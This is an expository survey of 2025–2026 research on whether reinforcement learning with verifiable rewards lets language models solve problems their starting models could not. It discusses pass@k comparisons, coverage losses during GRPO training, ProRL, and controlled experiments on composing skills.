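Since 2025, most tests of whether sampling discovers new behaviour have used problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples solutions to mathematics or programming problems, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Because RLVR trains on correctness rather than preferences, its results apply only partly to preference training. Every sample gets a fresh and nearly error-free label, which is a better signal than a frozen reward model provides. No judge can reward a reply that the policy never samples, so if RLVR failed to find new solutions even with this signal, that would count against sampling in preference training too. A success would be weaker evidence for preference training, because a reward model may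 be wrong about new replies. However, preference training can learn from two flawed replies when a judge ranks one above the other, whereas RLVR learns nothing from them if the program marks both wrong.

### Gaining at one attempt and losing at a thousand

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. To estimate it for a problem, researchers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the number $c$ that are right. The estimate is the chance that $k$ of these samples, picked at random, include a right one:

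$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves problem A in 20% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and B in none.

| Attempts per problem | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% |

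The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the original overtakes it at 11 attempts. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. Pass@k at large $k$ helps show whether training has led to solutions that the starting model would not produce in any realistic number of tries.

### The starting model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for many published models. For mathematics, they used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, all trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. They also tested two programming models and one that solves geometry problems from images.

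The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, two models with especially strong training began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models but fell behind as $k$ grew.

The 7B starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though only two problems were checked.

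Their own training run of Qwen 2.5 7B shows how the loss develops. The table gives results for GRPO on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

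Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with little loss of coverage. Another 300 steps raised the score by 3.2 points at one attempt but lowered it by 4.4 points at 256. Five other algorithms, including PPO, gave results similar to GRPO's early ones, and some slightly exceeded the starting model at 256 attempts. The loss of coverage is therefore clearer in longer runs.

By contrast, a 7B model trained on the written reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its starting model at every $k$. This supports the view that new solutions have to come from outside the model. But Xu and colleagues' PPO model solved far more CodeContests problems than its starting model even with 1,000 attempts, so the starting model does not always catch up.

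### Lucky guesses

A right answer found once in thousands of samples may be a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing also helps the starting model more, because its answers are more varied.

Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, to check whether the reasoning was valid. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the starting model had at least one validly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The starting model then had valid solutions to five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

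These checks cover few problems, but the programming results support them. The starting models overtook the trained ones there too, and a program has to pass a whole set of tests, which is very hard to do by guessing. Guessing may inflate the starting models' lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Gains and losses problem by problem

A model can start solving some problems and stop solving others while its pass@k stays the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted both changes in *The Invisible Leash?*. Because a language model could in principle write any text, they measured *empirical support*, the set of questions a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. They used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and 1,024 or more for most other tasks.

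| Trained model | Questions solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two batches of samples from the same model would also solve slightly different sets of questions, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. A model that fails a question 8,192 times may still be able to solve it, since its true success rate could be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

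Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same 7B model on the same mathematics dataset. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 63.2% of the Minerva problems. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 66.9%, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered it to 55.2%. With one attempt per problem, the model trained with DAPO solved 40.8%, compared with 36.0% for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

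### Prolonged training

The first two rows of the table are relevant to the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that its starting model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues describe the method as using GRPO with a KL penalty and resetting the reference model from time to time, so that the model keeps exploring during a long run. *ProRL* and *The Invisible Leash?* share four authors.

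Wu and colleagues retested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that includes tasks on which ProRL's developers had reported large gains. The starting model often gave answers in a format the checking program did not expect, while ProRL, which had trained on such puzzles, usually got the format right. The researchers clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before comparing the two models.

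| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Transforming rows of digits | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
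| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The starting model eventually reached ProRL's score on nine of the 15 plotted tasks. ProRL kept its lead on three and fell behind on the other three. The results support *ProRL* on some tasks but suggest that its gains were a small part of what training changed.

In graph colouring with 20 points, how much ProRL appears to add to the starting model depends on the number of attempts allowed. With 16 attempts, the starting model solved 4% of the puzzles and ProRL solved all of them, which looks like a new ability. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solved 90%, though few people would draw that many samples to solve one puzzle.

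### Why training loses solutions

In theory, reweighting should not lose solutions. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective never solves a problem less often than the starting model, so, as Wu and colleagues prove, pass@k can't fall for any $k$. The losses must therefore come from training in practice, which uses few samples per problem and shares parameters across all problems.

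Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to one cause of the missing gains. GRPO compares each sample's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of its group and divides by the spread $\sigma_r$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps the formula defined:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

A positive value makes the sample more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every sample in the group is wrong, all the values are zero and the problem has no effect on the policy. Online DPO stops improving for the same reason in Xie and colleagues' example, where the judge keeps comparing the worse reply with itself.

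A group of eight samples will usually miss a solution that the model finds 1% of the time. Updates from easier problems still change the shared parameters and may make that solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a method that protects such problems during training. Most of its advantage came from not losing problems that the starting model could sometimes solve, so the method preserves coverage rather than expanding it.

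Losses on some problems can also hide gains on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. This is compatible with the formula for GRPO if some later samples succeeded, which eight failures don't rule out.

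### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that the usual benchmarks contain too many problems that starting models can already solve, which leaves little incentive to learn anything new. They designed a task that no model could have seen before, using 25 string-changing functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts marks around every letter. The model must work out the output without running any code.

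The experiment had two stages:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct saw each function's definition and wrote solutions to single-function problems. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the rest, so that it had to memorise what each name does.
- The model then trained with GRPO on problems that gave only the names, such as func_15(func_16(x)). The reward depended only on the final answer. The combinations in the test used functions that had not appeared in this stage.

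A problem's level is the number of functions it nests. Training on single functions alone raised Level 1 accuracy to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% at Level 2 and near zero at higher levels. Training that included Level 2 problems raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, although the model had never trained on problems nested that deeply.

The researchers also tried *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model samples solutions to the Level 2 problems and imitates the correct ones. It reached only 15% at Level 2, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% at Level 3, so sampling and exact labels alone were not enough. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong solutions less likely, whereas rejection fine-tuning discards them. Tajwar and colleagues had found a similar benefit in preference training.

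At Levels 1 and 2, the starting model caught up with the trained model as the number of attempts, $k$, grew, as in Yue and colleagues' work. At the harder levels, it fell further behind. At Level 5, the trained model led by about 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made occasional successes more frequent, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts.

The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic moves of both tasks solved 17% of three-number Countdown problems. After practising nested functions on strings, it solved 35%. A model that had the same practice but hadn't learned Countdown's basic moves failed completely.

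The design rules out prior knowledge of the functions, but not of nesting, which must have been common in the computer code Llama was trained on. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's answers to Level 3 problems ignored the nesting. Fine-tuning on single functions may have caused this. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the original model had.

### New skills or more reliable steps

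*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation of how training can enable a model to solve problems it practically never solved before, without teaching it a new skill. Training can do this just by making the model's existing steps more reliable, because the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes 20 steps about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time.

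Reliable steps can only partly explain Yuan and colleagues' results, because a model also had to learn to carry one result into the next step. Their model with 90% accuracy on single functions should have solved about 73% of Level 3 problems if reliable steps were enough, but it solved almost none.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol within 256 tokens. Solving the hard problems one rule at a time would take more than 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

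With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems, but none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. The trained model could solve problems from these groups within 16 attempts, although its training had included none from either group. At first it applied individual rules more reliably. Later it combined several rules into one valid step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems. Rejection fine-tuning also produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

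Guessing cannot explain this result, and the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern when it learned to simplify logical circuits, but nobody can inspect its earlier training in the same way. The shortcuts in both tasks combine rules that the model had already learned.

### Where the limit seems to lie

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on chains of three to five algebra problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without them, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve the separate parts. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise conclude from experiments on writing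 programs that reinforcement learning maintains the depth of combination learned in fine-tuning but doesn't increase it.

Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the first training problems were. Yuan and colleagues began with two nested functions, which their starting model could solve given enough attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained directly on four nested functions, where right answers were rare, and accuracy stayed below 3%. When the model first had supervised practice on combined functions, accuracy started at 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 50% and 61%. Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones. In each successful case, the model could earn a reward on some problems, and what it learned from them helped with harder ones. Tajwar and colleagues' learner reached very rare replies in small steps for much the same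 reason.

A few solutions from a teacher can help when a model doesn't find correct ones by sampling. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME and MATH problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points compared with the starting models. They then ran three rounds in which each model first imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then trained with GRPO. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. The teacher's solutions contained information that the models had not found by sampling, so the gain doesn't show what sampling can achieve alone.

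Problems that require a new kind of idea have proved harder. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that the models seldom learned to combine those skills. On problems that required a strategy not used in training, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with combinations. Its model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects, and its score on new combinations of familiar effects rose from near zero to 60–70%. On new kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths, the score stayed near zero.

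The dispute has therefore narrowed, though researchers still disagree about what counts as a new ability. On standard benchmarks, ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already reach, though the model loses some rare ones. In controlled tasks, RLVR can teach a model to produce combinations that the starting model practically never writes, if easier problems lead up to them. These experiments used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so they don't establish a limit for the much larger systems of late 2026.

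Those systems have produced solutions that no human data contained. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The published accounts don't separate what the model learned in training from what it found by searching while working on the problem, so the proof doesn't show that training took the model beyond what its starting version could have found with enough search.
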